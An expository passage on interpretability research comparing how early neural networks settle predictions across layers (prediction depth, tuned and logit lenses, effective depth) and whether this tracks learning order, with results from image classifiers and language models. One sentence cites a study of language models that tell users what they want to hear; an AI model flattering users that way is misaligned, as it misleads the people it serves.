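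A linear classifier can be too powerful a readout for measuring depth. When Baldock and colleagues tried one on VGG16 and CIFAR-10, it classified the entire training set correctly after the first convolution, so hardly any training image would have had a depth above 1. That convolution turns each image into 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, while the training set has at most 50,000 images. A linear classifier with more weights per class than there are images can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so this readout could do the sorting itself. Votes among neighbours become fully accurate only once the network has grouped the images by class. Their accuracy also depends on exactly where the readout is placed. It was lower just after the operation that sets negative numbers to zero than just before it, and Baldock and colleagues measured before it.

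A prediction depth of 5 also doesn't mean that the image needs five layers. One could measure how many it needs by training networks of different depths without the image and finding the shallowest one that gets it right. Baldock and colleagues noted that this would take a lot of compute. It would also measure something different from prediction depth, because networks of different depths have different inductive biases, and which of two images is harder can depend on the network's depth.

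Being able to read an answer at one layer does not show that later layers use it, which is a causal question. For the ostrich type, the right answer was readable at layer 4, but the final answer was usually different. Something similar happens in language models when the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy measured with a tuned lens peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance level by the last.

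*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* therefore tests the lens by intervening in the models. It takes the activity after layer 18 of the 24 layers of Pythia 410M and searches for the directions whose removal changes the lens's probabilities most. Removing a direction means setting the activity along it to its average over many texts. The paper then removes the same directions inside the model, runs the remaining layers and measures how far the output moves. The effects on the lens and on the model have a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction has a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

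In another test, on the smaller Pythia 160M, they replaced the activity along the ten most important directions with values from a different text and checked whether the lens's probabilities and the model's output shifted in the same way. The tuned lens matched the model better than the logit lens did, and both matched it better in late layers than in early ones. The claim that networks settle answers early therefore depends on readings from the layers where the match is weaker. Both tests report averages over many words, so they make it likely that the lens relies on information that the model uses in general, but a particular answer that is readable at layer 5 may still not be what produced the output. Baldock and colleagues did not run a comparable test on their image classifiers.

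### What happens after the answer stops changing

A low prediction depth does not save computation by itself, because an ordinary network still runs the remaining layers. Some systems do stop early, once confidence in an intermediate answer is high enough.

The later layers also keep having an effect. On easy images, the winning class gains votes from layer to layer long after the winner is clear. In the tuned lens experiments, though, skipping any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first hardly worsened its predictions. But 31 of the 32 layers still ran each time, so we can infer little from this about the effect of removing every layer after a certain point.

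In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) measured how far into the network predictions keep changing in ten language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the tuned lens to track each word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it) and found the point by which 90% of the total change in surprisal was complete. This point fell in the last fifth of the network for 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model. A model's first choice of word may therefore stop changing well before its probabilities do.

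Because the 90% point bunches up near the end, Riccio and Maturo used an average position instead, which they call resolution depth:

D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|.

Here s_i is the word's surprisal after layer i, and v_i is the position of step i on a scale from 0 (input) to 1 (output). In a made-up four-layer model, the steps are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If a word's surprisal goes 8, 4, 2, 2, 2, its resolution depth is (4 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375)/6, or about 0.21. If it goes 8, 8, 8, 6, 2, the total change is the same but the resolution depth is about 0.79.

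Riccio and Maturo tried to predict how long people look at each word when they read. Across eight collections of reading times combined, people spent slightly longer on words with a high resolution depth than on equally surprising words with a low one, though the effect varied between collections. Prediction depth on its own did not improve the predictions of reading time. Human reading times are at best indirect evidence about a model's computation, but the comparison suggests that prediction depth, the layer at which the top word stops changing, misses much of how a prediction develops.

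They also cite a finding that even in untrained networks, the top-ranked words become fixed in order through the layers, the first choice before the second and so on. Some of the pattern a lens shows may therefore come from the network's design. A depth measurement is easier to interpret alongside a control, the same measurement on a network with random weights.

The lens itself can also introduce error. Riccio and Maturo used the tuned lenses released by the method's developers, who, they report, now describe them as severely undertrained. Lenses trained with Muon, a newer method for updating weights, come much closer to the models' outputs. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of language models that tell users what they want to hear, already uses Muon to train its lenses. A poor lens will sometimes disagree with the final answer at a layer where a better one would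 agree, so the released lenses probably make prediction depths look larger than they are. Riccio and Maturo leave open how much their result would change with better lenses.

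## Whether training favours networks that settle their answers early

A trained network usually settles easy images in fewer layers than hard ones. That is a comparison between inputs to one network with fixed weights, whereas line 2 of the chain, that networks favour fast computation, is about which network training produces. Suppose two 16-layer networks, P and Q, both get every training image right and both settle garden birds earlier than ostriches, but P settles the average image at layer 5 and Q at layer 14. If training nearly always produces networks like P, even though networks like Q fit the data equally well, it has an inductive bias towards shallow computation. Only a bias of this kind resembles a prior, because a prior ranks possible solutions, not inputs. Testing for it means comparing networks, for example by adding layers or changing the training method.

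### Adding layers to an image classifier

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers with different numbers of layers and compared their effective depths. For each layer, they averaged the activity over all training images of a class to get a centre for that class. They then assigned each training image to the class with the nearest centre and counted the errors. If err_i is the share of wrong assignments at layer i and ε is a small tolerance, then

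effective depth = the smallest i such that err_i ≤ ε.

If no layer meets the tolerance, the effective depth is set to L, the number of layers. This measure compares each layer with the training labels, whereas prediction depth compares each layer with the network's final answers.

Earlier work had found that by the end of training, activity in the second-to-last layer clusters tightly around the class centres, a pattern called neural collapse. Galanti and colleagues looked for the same clustering in earlier layers. Their minimal depth hypothesis is that each training set has a number L₀ for a given type of network, and that training any network of that type with at least L₀ layers will leave the classes nearly sorted at layer L₀ and every later layer. They state the hypothesis for convolutional and fully connected networks whose layers are all the same size, trained with weight decay, which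 penalizes large weights.

In their main experiment, they trained convolutional networks with 400 filters per layer on CIFAR-10. In every network with eight or more hidden layers, the eighth layer and all later ones sorted close to 100% of the training images. They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with five sets of starting weights per network. For a given tolerance, the effective depth hardly changed as they added layers, because the extra layers came after the point where the images were sorted.

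This is the most direct evidence for a bias towards shallow computation, since a deep network could in principle have spread the sorting over all its layers. But Galanti and colleagues add that the depth reached through training may not be the lowest possible. Showing that it is would require finding the smallest number of layers with which any setting of the weights can sort the classes. If five layers could do it and training always takes eight, training leaves spare layers unused but does not minimize depth. The result also depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.02, a ten-layer network of the same kind had an effective depth of 5, so the next few layers were sorting out the last 2% of the images.

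### Why random labels raise the effective depth

Galanti and colleagues also trained ten-layer networks after replacing some of the labels with random ones. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.02, the effective depth rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.01, it rose from 5 to 10, the maximum for a ten-layer network, when only 2% were random.

Capacity is part of the explanation. An image with a random label usually looks like the members of a different class, so the network has to treat it as an exception, and a network of fixed width needs more layers to fit more and more exceptions. The 1% error tolerance also contributes. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about one in ten is right by chance, so a layer that sorted every image by its true class would still have an error of 1.8%. To meet the tolerance, a layer has to sort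 almost half of the mislabelled images by their wrong labels. The jump from 5 to 10 may come entirely from this small group, while the network sorts the other 98% as early as before. That would agree with the finding of Baldock and colleagues that networks settle mislabelled training images late.

Since this experiment changes the data, it shows that harder training sets need more layers, but not which of several equally good networks training picks. Galanti and colleagues use it to predict accuracy. They argue that a network should do well on new images if its effective depth is lower than the depth needed to fit the same data with some labels randomized. For handwritten digits, this gave an estimated upper limit of 10% on the error rate, which was about 0.75%. The older formulas they tried gave limits above 3,000, which are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For CIFAR-10, their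 own limit was much looser, at 53% to 66% for a true error of about 27%.

### Short paths and low rank

Two other well-known results measure something other than shallow computation, though they sound like evidence for it. One concerns residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does.

Because of the addition, a signal can go through a block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied a network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, where more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. The gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, so almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. The researchers then retrained the network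 with a random 23 of the 54 blocks in each step, so that it used mostly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The length of a path does not determine where the network settles an answer. A path that skips the first 49 blocks and goes through the last five is short, but its contribution arrives at the very end, so a network made up of short paths could still have high prediction depths. In one respect, path length is the better measure of sequential computation, because it counts operations that build on one another. But the short paths exist because of the residual design. When Veit and colleagues removed a single block from the trained network, its accuracy usually barely changed, whereas removing any layer from a VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Their result helps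 to explain why very deep residual networks can be trained, but it is not a comparison of solutions of different depths that fit the data equally well.

The other result concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. A layer with 512 units has a rank of 9 if its activity for every image is a mixture of the same nine patterns. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deep networks tend towards a low effective rank, a smoothed version of this count, both before and after training. They conjecture that as a network gets deeper, functions with low-rank activity take up a larger share of all the functions it can express. Low rank is a kind of narrowness, because it means a layer represents few independent features. Adding layers strengthens the bias, so it can hardly be a preference for using few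 of them.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, explain one way this can happen, using a linear network trained without weight decay. If every weight matrix has the same overall size, matrices that concentrate it in a few directions pass on a stronger signal, and the advantage grows with each multiplication. With K classes, neural collapse uses K − 1 directions. Compared with a solution that uses only r equally strong directions, its output is smaller by a factor of

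(r/(K − 1))^(L/2),

where L is the number of weight matrices between the features and the output. For ten classes and r = 5, the factor is 0.56 when L = 2 and 0.05 when L = 10. The low-rank solution gives more confident answers, although it separates the classes less well. In random starting conditions, greater width pushes training the other way, towards higher rank. For the rank of the weight matrices themselves, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, found that weight decay is essential, so even this bias depends on what one measures and how one trains.

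### A network that sorts its images last

Training can favour networks that settle their answers early only if some networks that fit the training data settle them late. The 0-Hinge experiment by Baldock and colleagues shows that such late-settling networks exist and that a training method can produce them. They had noticed that images with a low prediction depth tend to have a large output margin, the gap between the network's two highest class scores. On CIFAR-10 test images, the correlation between prediction depth and output margin was −0.70. They therefore tried to train a network with tiny margins, expecting it to settle its answers late.

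The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the score of the right class pulls further ahead of the others, so training goes on widening the margin after the answer is right. The 0-Hinge loss does not reward this. If z_i is the score of the right class and z_j the score of another class, the loss is in effect

Σ max(0, z_j − z_i), summed over all the other classes j,

which is zero as soon as no other class has a higher score than the right one. Baldock and colleagues minimized it with a very small learning rate, computing each step from all the training images at once. For comparison, they trained a network in the usual way, with cross-entropy, small random batches and a large initial learning rate. Both networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, because computing each step from all the images is expensive.

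The average output margin was about 0.0002 with the 0-Hinge loss and about 16 with ordinary training. The 0-Hinge network grouped its training images correctly only in its last layers. Votes among neighbours were otherwise only slightly more accurate than in an untrained network, which suggests that the 0-Hinge network had learned little that would carry over to new images.

So early settling does not follow from the architecture alone. Since the loss, the batch size and the learning rate all changed together, we can't tell which of them mattered, and Baldock and colleagues say that many unknowns may have contributed. In ordinary training, early layers may sort the images because the loss keeps rewarding wider margins, which are easier to reach if the early layers begin separating the classes. The shallowness would then be a side effect of rewarding confident answers, not something that training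 favours for its own sake.

### Easy words and hard problems in language models

Two sets of experiments on language models seem to contradict each other. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, conclude that models use fewer layers for easier tasks. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, conclude that the depth of processing does not vary with the complexity of the input.

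Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion weights and recorded the layer at which the word the model eventually chose first ranked top. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When Pythia correctly completed a fact with a three-part answer, such as "New York City", the first part ranked top at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20, and the third, which is easy to predict from the first two, at about layer 12.

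The result for short grammatical words could also arise because the lens ranks common words first by default. At the first layer of Pythia, the top-ranked word is one of the ten most frequent tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. About 80% of these early guesses later change. If the lens ranks "the" first in the early layers almost regardless of the text, the model will seem to have found the right answer early whenever that answer is "the". Counting from the last time the word reaches the top gives a similar ordering but doesn't remove the problem, because a default guess that happens to be right need not change. The three-part answers are better evidence, since "City" is not a default guess.

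Gupta and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on the lens. They recorded a model's activity at one layer while it judged whether a text was positive or negative, then inserted that activity at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter from A to D when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. The model therefore seems to determine the kind of answer to give before choosing among the options. This is good evidence that the model processes a single task in an early and a late stage, though the test doesn't compare easy questions with hard ones.

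Csordás and colleagues did compare them. Their method is to skip a layer while the model processes the first part of a text, then measure how much this changes the computations of later layers at later positions in the text. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l, the depth score is

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l.

In a made-up model with four layers and effects of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the score is (4 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8, or about 1.6. With effects of 1, 1, 3 and 3, it is 3. If harder problems required longer chains of computation, late layers should matter more and the score should rise. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score stayed flat, both across the difficulty levels of a set of mathematics problems and across questions that combine different numbers of facts. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

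The difference between the measures accounts for much of the conflict. The lens shows when the next word becomes readable, whereas the depth score shows which layers produce something the model uses for later words. Suppose that, for every word, layers 1 to 16 of a model gather information that later positions will need, and the layers above them only choose the next word. "The" might then become readable at layer 5 and "cathedral" at layer 20, with the same depth score for both. Csordás and colleagues found this kind of division. Skipping layers in the second half hardly affected later positions but did affect the next word.

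The two papers also measure difficulty differently. Gupta and colleagues mostly compare single words, whereas Csordás and colleagues compare whole problems. A model can deal with a harder problem by writing more words, so extra difficulty may lead to more forward passes rather than deeper ones. But this doesn't fully explain why their results differ. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the activity at one position with an uninformative average, from a given layer on, to find the layer after which the model no longer needed that position. If a model worked through a sum step by step within one forward pass, it would need the later numbers until a deeper layer than the earlier ones. In the arithmetic example they show for Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that.

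This pattern has exceptions. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was clearest in a design that reuses the same layers several times, especially when the model was trained to predict the answers but not the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not produce this effect. As with the 0-Hinge network, how a model uses its layers depends on how it was trained.

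All of these comparisons are between inputs to one model. Csordás and colleagues also ran a test between models, which bears on the choice between solutions. They tried to predict the activity at each layer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights from each layer of one with 1.5 billion, using a linear formula. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. The larger model seems to stretch a similar computation over more layers.

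The image classifiers of Galanti and colleagues behaved differently, in that they had sorted their training images by about the same layer regardless of how many layers followed. This may be because extra layers can add little once a classifier has sorted all its training images, while a language model can always slightly improve its probabilities for the next word. The comparison is loose because the Qwen models also differ in width, and a match between layers doesn't measure effective depth. Still, it is a reason not to assume that results for small image classifiers also hold for language models.

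### Small circuits instead of shallow ones

Researchers have recently studied a different quantity that training might minimize, the size of a circuit. A circuit here is a network of simple logical operations (AND, OR and NOT), and its size is the number of operations. A chain of ten operations is smaller but deeper than a thousand operations side by side, so a bias towards small circuits is not the same as a bias towards few layers.

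Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects circuit size to the weights of a residual network. The starting point is a measure of how much of the network one could delete. In its simplest form, one multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it, then adds up the results:

R = Σ |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖.

By an approximate argument, one can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by no more than about ε. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that leaves about 10,000 connections, even if the network had a billion. The rigorous proofs use a more complicated version of R, but the idea is still that a network with a low R contains a small circuit that gives nearly the same output.

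The theory applies to functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many operations. (Halving the error of an average estimated by random sampling takes four times as many samples.) For such functions, Jacot proves bounds in both directions between circuit size and the network measure R, but the bounds are not tight. A network that fits the data with the lowest possible R is only guaranteed to correspond to a circuit of at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 operations, the network's circuit could have up to about a million.

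Layers do appear in one half of the result. When turning a circuit into a network, Jacot measures the circuit not by its plain size but by

(Σ n_ℓ^(2/3))^(3/2),

where n_ℓ is the number of operations in layer ℓ. For 100 operations in a single layer, this gives 100. For the same 100 operations spread over four layers it gives 200, and for a chain of 100 layers it gives 1,000. This looks like a penalty on depth, and it would be the closest thing in the theory to a preference for shallow computation. However, Jacot thinks that the exponent 2/3 is probably an artefact of the proof or of the way R is defined.

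The theorem also compares solutions but doesn't establish which one training will find. Jacot describes it as a first step and leaves the proof that gradient descent reaches networks with a low R to later work. Based on early, unpublished investigations, Jacot thinks training may add roughly one small circuit at a time, each when the network escapes a plateau in the loss. Like the greedy learning described in the first section, this process could still end in a deep computation.

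## Evidence that examples learned early are settled in early layers

The step from line 1 of the chain to line 2 assumes that a network uses few layers to compute what it learns in few training steps. Researchers have tested a version of this premise by measuring the iteration learned and the prediction depth of the same examples. If the premise holds for examples, those learned later should have greater prediction depths.

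### The correlation in image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues ran this test on three network designs (ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers) and four sets of small images (clothes, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each of the twelve combinations, they used the 250 networks from their comparison of training and held-out images. They recorded each image's prediction depth and iteration learned in every network that had not trained on it.

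For VGG16, the correlation between the two was 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.79 on clothes, 0.77 on house numbers and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that there is no linear trend. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit on one quantity accounts for between 49% and 69% of the variation in the other. The trend also held for the other two designs and for images that the networks had trained on.

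Averaging may partly explain the size of these figures. Baldock and colleagues report them beside a plot of averages but don't say whether they calculated them from single readings or from averages over many networks. The difference can be large. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, but in any one network half of the variation in each measure is random and unrelated to the random variation in the other. A single network would then show a correlation of only 0.4. Averaging each image over 25 networks, about the number that leave out any given image, would reduce the random part to about 4% of the variation and raise the correlation to 0.77.

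Both measures also depend on the network's final answer, which can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose a network has no good answer for a blurred photograph and happens to answer "frog" when training ends. Few earlier training stages or layers would have given "frog", so the photograph gets a late step and a late layer, even though the answer is a fluke. Such flukes may be common on CIFAR-100, where VGG16 got only 45% of new images right and the correlation was highest. But they should be much rarer among training images, and the trend appears there too, so flukes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

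For the large majority of the clothing images, a vote among raw pixels already gives the final answer, so most of them have a depth of 0. The coefficient of 0.79 therefore probably reflects the difference between these images and the rest more than a steady rise from layer to layer.

Neither order changes completely from one network to the next. If either did, a correlation between them would mean little. Baldock and colleagues found that an example's depth is stable across their networks, and Hacohen and colleagues found that different networks learn examples in a similar order. Baldock and colleagues think both findings reflect the same regularity.

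### Random labels

If images learned early are also settled in early layers, accuracy should change from layer to layer in a finished network much as it changed from step to step during training. Baldock and colleagues checked this by giving random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and training VGG16 on the result for 15,000 steps, with five sets of starting weights. They then plotted the network's accuracy over the course of training, and the accuracy of the vote among neighbours at each layer of the trained network, from the pixels to the output.

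If a photograph of a ship has the random label "frog", the network tends to answer "ship" early in training, because it treats mislabelled images as members of their original class. Later it begins to fit the random labels, and its answer changes to "frog". On the first graph, agreement with the original labels therefore falls while agreement with the random ones rises. The second graph shows the same fall and rise. In the finished network, early layers tend to place the photograph among the ships, and late layers move it to the frogs.

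This is stronger evidence than a correlation between naturally easy and naturally hard images, because the researchers chose which images to make hard. The ship would have been an ordinary training image with its own label, but with the label "frog", the network takes longer to learn it and settles it in a later layer. So the link between learning time and layer cannot depend only on fixed properties of the photograph, such as its contrast or amount of detail. But the random label changes both learning time and layer, so the experiment cannot show that learning an image later causes the network to settle it in a later layer.

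The graphs also describe groups of images, so two curves can have the same shape even if different images produce them. For example, a network might get half of its unaltered images right by step 1,000 and half right by layer 4, with little overlap between the two halves. Only the image-by-image correlation rules this out.

Natural images can behave similarly to the mislabelled ship. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) notes that, in earlier results, accuracy fell during the first passes through the data on images that networks rarely classify correctly unless they have trained on them. Presumably the network first learns the classes these images resemble, as with the birds photographed against a blue sky.

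*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes work by Doimo and colleagues on ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, whose layers separated broad classes before finer ones. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues followed the same order during training, separating animals from plants before birds from fish. This further parallel between layer order and learning order is only suggestive, because the networks are very different and broad classes may not be the easier ones.

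### A language model answering multiple-choice questions

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger models and for tasks other than image classification, but left testing this for later work. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested the correlation on the language model Pythia 12B, whose developers had released copies from 143 evenly spaced points in its training. Belrose and colleagues gave every copy the same multiple-choice questions, without worked examples, and used its answers to find the iteration learned for each question. They then measured prediction depths in the finished model with the tuned lens and, for comparison, with the logit lens.

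For each task, they ranked the questions by iteration learned and by prediction depth, then calculated the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions.

| Task | Right by guessing | Right at the end of training | Correlation, tuned lens | Correlation, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 76.1% | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | – | 0.381 (F1 score) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
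| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 69.7% | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50% | 64.7% | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | about 25% | 32.4% | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 91.9% | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande (what a gap in a sentence refers to) | 50% | 63.9% | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 25% | 21.4% | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 50% | 53.0% | 0.409 | −0.099 |
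| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33% | 40.4% | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE (a smaller test of the same kind) | 50% | 60.0% | 0.156 | 0.347 |

(An F1 score combines the share of duplicates the model finds with the share of its reported duplicates that are real, so it has no simple guessing level.)

With the tuned lens, the correlation is positive on all eleven tasks, with a median of 0.530. The squared coefficient, which is the share of the variation in ranks that the two orders have in common, is about 2% for RTE, 28% at the median and 44% for PiQA. The coefficients can also be converted into how often, in a random pair of questions, the one learned earlier also has the lower depth. By chance this would happen in half of pairs. If the data follow a bell curve without ties, it happens in about 55% of pairs on RTE, 68% at the median and 74% on PiQA.

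These coefficients are lower than those for VGG16, but they don't show that the link is weaker in language models. They come from one training run of one model, so random variation isn't averaged out. Undertrained lenses may also add noise to the depth measurements, which would normally pull the correlation towards zero.

On several tasks, Pythia 12B was hardly better than guessing. For those tasks, "learned" means only that the model's answer stopped changing. On LogiQA, the model did worse than random guessing would on average, yet the correlation was 0.498, almost the same as the 0.530 on SciQ, where the model got 91.9% right. So a clear correlation can appear even when the model hasn't learned the task.

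A default answer could produce such a correlation. Suppose the model leans towards "yes" on a task it cannot do, both in its early layers and early in training, and ends up answering "yes" to 80% of the questions. Those questions would get early steps and low depths. The other 20% would get late steps and high depths, because their answers would move away from "yes" only later in training and in later layers. The two orders would agree even if the answers had nothing to do with the questions. Belrose and colleagues do not test for this, so the best evidence comes from PiQA, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where the model clearly could do much of the task and the coefficients are 0.660, 0.577 and 0.530.

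The correlation also depends on the readout. On QQP, it is 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, for the same model, questions and training record. The tuned lens gave the higher coefficient on eight of the eleven tasks, all except MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. Belrose and colleagues present the test as a way to validate prediction depth, reasoning that a good measure of difficulty should agree with an established one. But it would be circular to prefer the tuned lens for that reason and then cite its higher correlations as independent evidence that learning order and depth are related. The intervention tests on the Pythia models give separate grounds for preferring it.

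### Shortcuts: the domino experiment

Murali and colleagues address shortcuts directly, which neither of these tests does. They start with two premises about easy features, one on layers and one on training time, and add a third, that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. The only link between the three premises is the word "easy". Murali and colleagues conclude that monitoring the first layers early in training can help reveal harmful shortcuts.

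They tested the premise about harm on images built like dominoes, with a shortcut in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. In one version, the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half showed a coat or a dress. Each digit always appeared with the same garment, so a ResNet18 could get every label from either half. After training, the researchers blanked out the top half and measured the network's accuracy. A network that had relied on the garment would be almost unaffected, while one that had relied on the digit would have to guess between the two classes.

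The measure of difficulty is the average prediction depth of each set of images, shown in brackets in the table. Accuracies are averages over four runs.

| Shortcut (top half) | Core feature (bottom half) | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
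| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Patched Japanese characters (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

All six kinds of network scored about 99% or higher on ordinary test images, where the shortcut still worked. When the top half of the image was blank, the three kinds whose shortcut was deeper than the core feature did almost as well. Two of the other three did no better than guessing.

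The result for the patched characters is less clear. The patch had the lowest depth, so networks should have been most likely to use it as a shortcut, but accuracy on the core feature averaged 68.78% with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Some runs must have relied on the digits much more than others. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in depth between patch and digit, arguing that when two features are about equally difficult, the starting weights can determine which one the network uses. This is plausible, but the gap was 1.1 layers here and only 1.7 between digits and clothes, where all the runs stayed close to guessing. Three pairs with an easier shortcut are too few to show how large the gap must be for networks to use the shortcut consistently, or whether depth is the right scale for measuring it.

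A larger problem is that the experiment never varies depth and learning speed separately. Replacing photographs with digits as the shortcut lowers its depth, but digits are also quicker to learn, more uniform and higher in contrast. The results could be the same if networks chose whichever half they learned sooner, regardless of depth. Separating the two explanations would take two shortcuts that a network learns equally fast but settles in different layers, or two that it settles in the same layer but learns at different speeds. So the domino experiment supports the premise that a shortcut's difficulty relative to the core feature matters, but it doesn't show whether the relevant difficulty is depth or learning speed.

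### Watching shortcuts appear

Murali and colleagues came closer to observing both quantities at once by recording prediction depths during training. Half-trained networks often give no clear prediction, so the team added a rule for two-class classifiers. An image has no defined depth yet if the vote among neighbours is within 0.1 of an even split at any of the last three layers.

They applied this to the network for detecting collapsed lungs, which has 121 layers. After one pass through the data, the depths already formed clusters around layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two clusters, which they link to chest drains and irrelevant marks on the X-rays, stayed about the same size for the rest of training. The cluster at layer 88 grew as images that previously had no defined depth joined it. Images with a low depth were therefore assigned it early in training, and many with a high depth were assigned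 it later. But a cluster can keep its size while its members change, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether the same images stayed at layer 4 throughout.

In other experiments, the researchers changed the data and measured the effect on depth. When all the patients with collapsed lungs had chest drains, the average depth was 53.4. When none had drains, it was 75.3, with the same healthy patients for comparison. The result was similar for photographs of cows and birds. In one training set, 90% of the pictures showed cows on grass or birds on water. A ResNet18 trained on it settled many images in its first layer. It got 97.2% of the training images right, but only 59.9% of test images in which the backgrounds were swapped. When the researchers used equal numbers of pictures for each combination of animal and background, depths shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

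These comparisons give good reason to think that an available shortcut makes a network settle images in earlier layers. But they all compare depths in trained networks, and none tracks when the network learned each of the two features. Murali and colleagues also offer a theorem in support, but it has no term for training time either. It relates depth to "usable information", meaning how much a network of limited size can infer about the label from the image. Under several assumptions, including a clear separation between the depths in two datasets, the dataset with lower depths contains more usable information.

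### Examples that shallow models can classify

Murali and colleagues cite Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), among others, for the premise about training time. *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?* compared deep networks during training with fully trained shallow machine-learning models. The deep networks first learned the examples that the shallow models could classify, then the harder ones. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, the study used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as training data.

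"Shallow" in the title describes a separate model, although the title seems to link learning order to depth. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* explains that an example is shallow-learnable if methods other than deep learning classify it correctly. This shows that the example has a simple solution, but not how many layers the deep network uses to reach the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of large and small networks has the same limitation.

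Mangalam and Prabhu also found that every dataset they examined had some examples that the shallow models classified correctly and the deep ones did not. Adding layers can therefore cause errors on some easy examples. Something similar may happen within a single network, as with the ostrich type of image.

One result from Murali and colleagues suggests that depth and learning order may both follow from how well simple models can classify the data. They trained groups of linear models, which have no hidden layers, and measured the uncertainty of the predictions on each set of images. The average uncertainty was 0.107 for the patched Japanese characters, 0.491 for digits, 0.527 for clothes, 1.04 for the characters without patches and 1.593 for CIFAR-10. Prediction depth gives the same order, so a ranking by depth can match one computed without hidden layers.

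### From examples to whole solutions

Because the correlation holds across examples, an image for which VGG16 settled on its answer early in training is more likely than others to have a low prediction depth. Predicting depth this way is useful for finding shortcuts or mislabelled images.

Line 2 of the chain is a claim about which network training produces. The correlation does not help here because it does not depend on the overall level of either quantity. For example, the 16-layer networks P and Q from the previous section settle the average image at layers 5 and 14, respectively. Suppose both learn five images in the same order, at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

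| Iteration learned | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction depth in P** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Prediction depth in Q** | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The correlation is exactly 1 in both networks, but Q settles every image nine layers later than P. The correlation could be the same whether training tends to produce networks like P, networks like Q, or both equally often.

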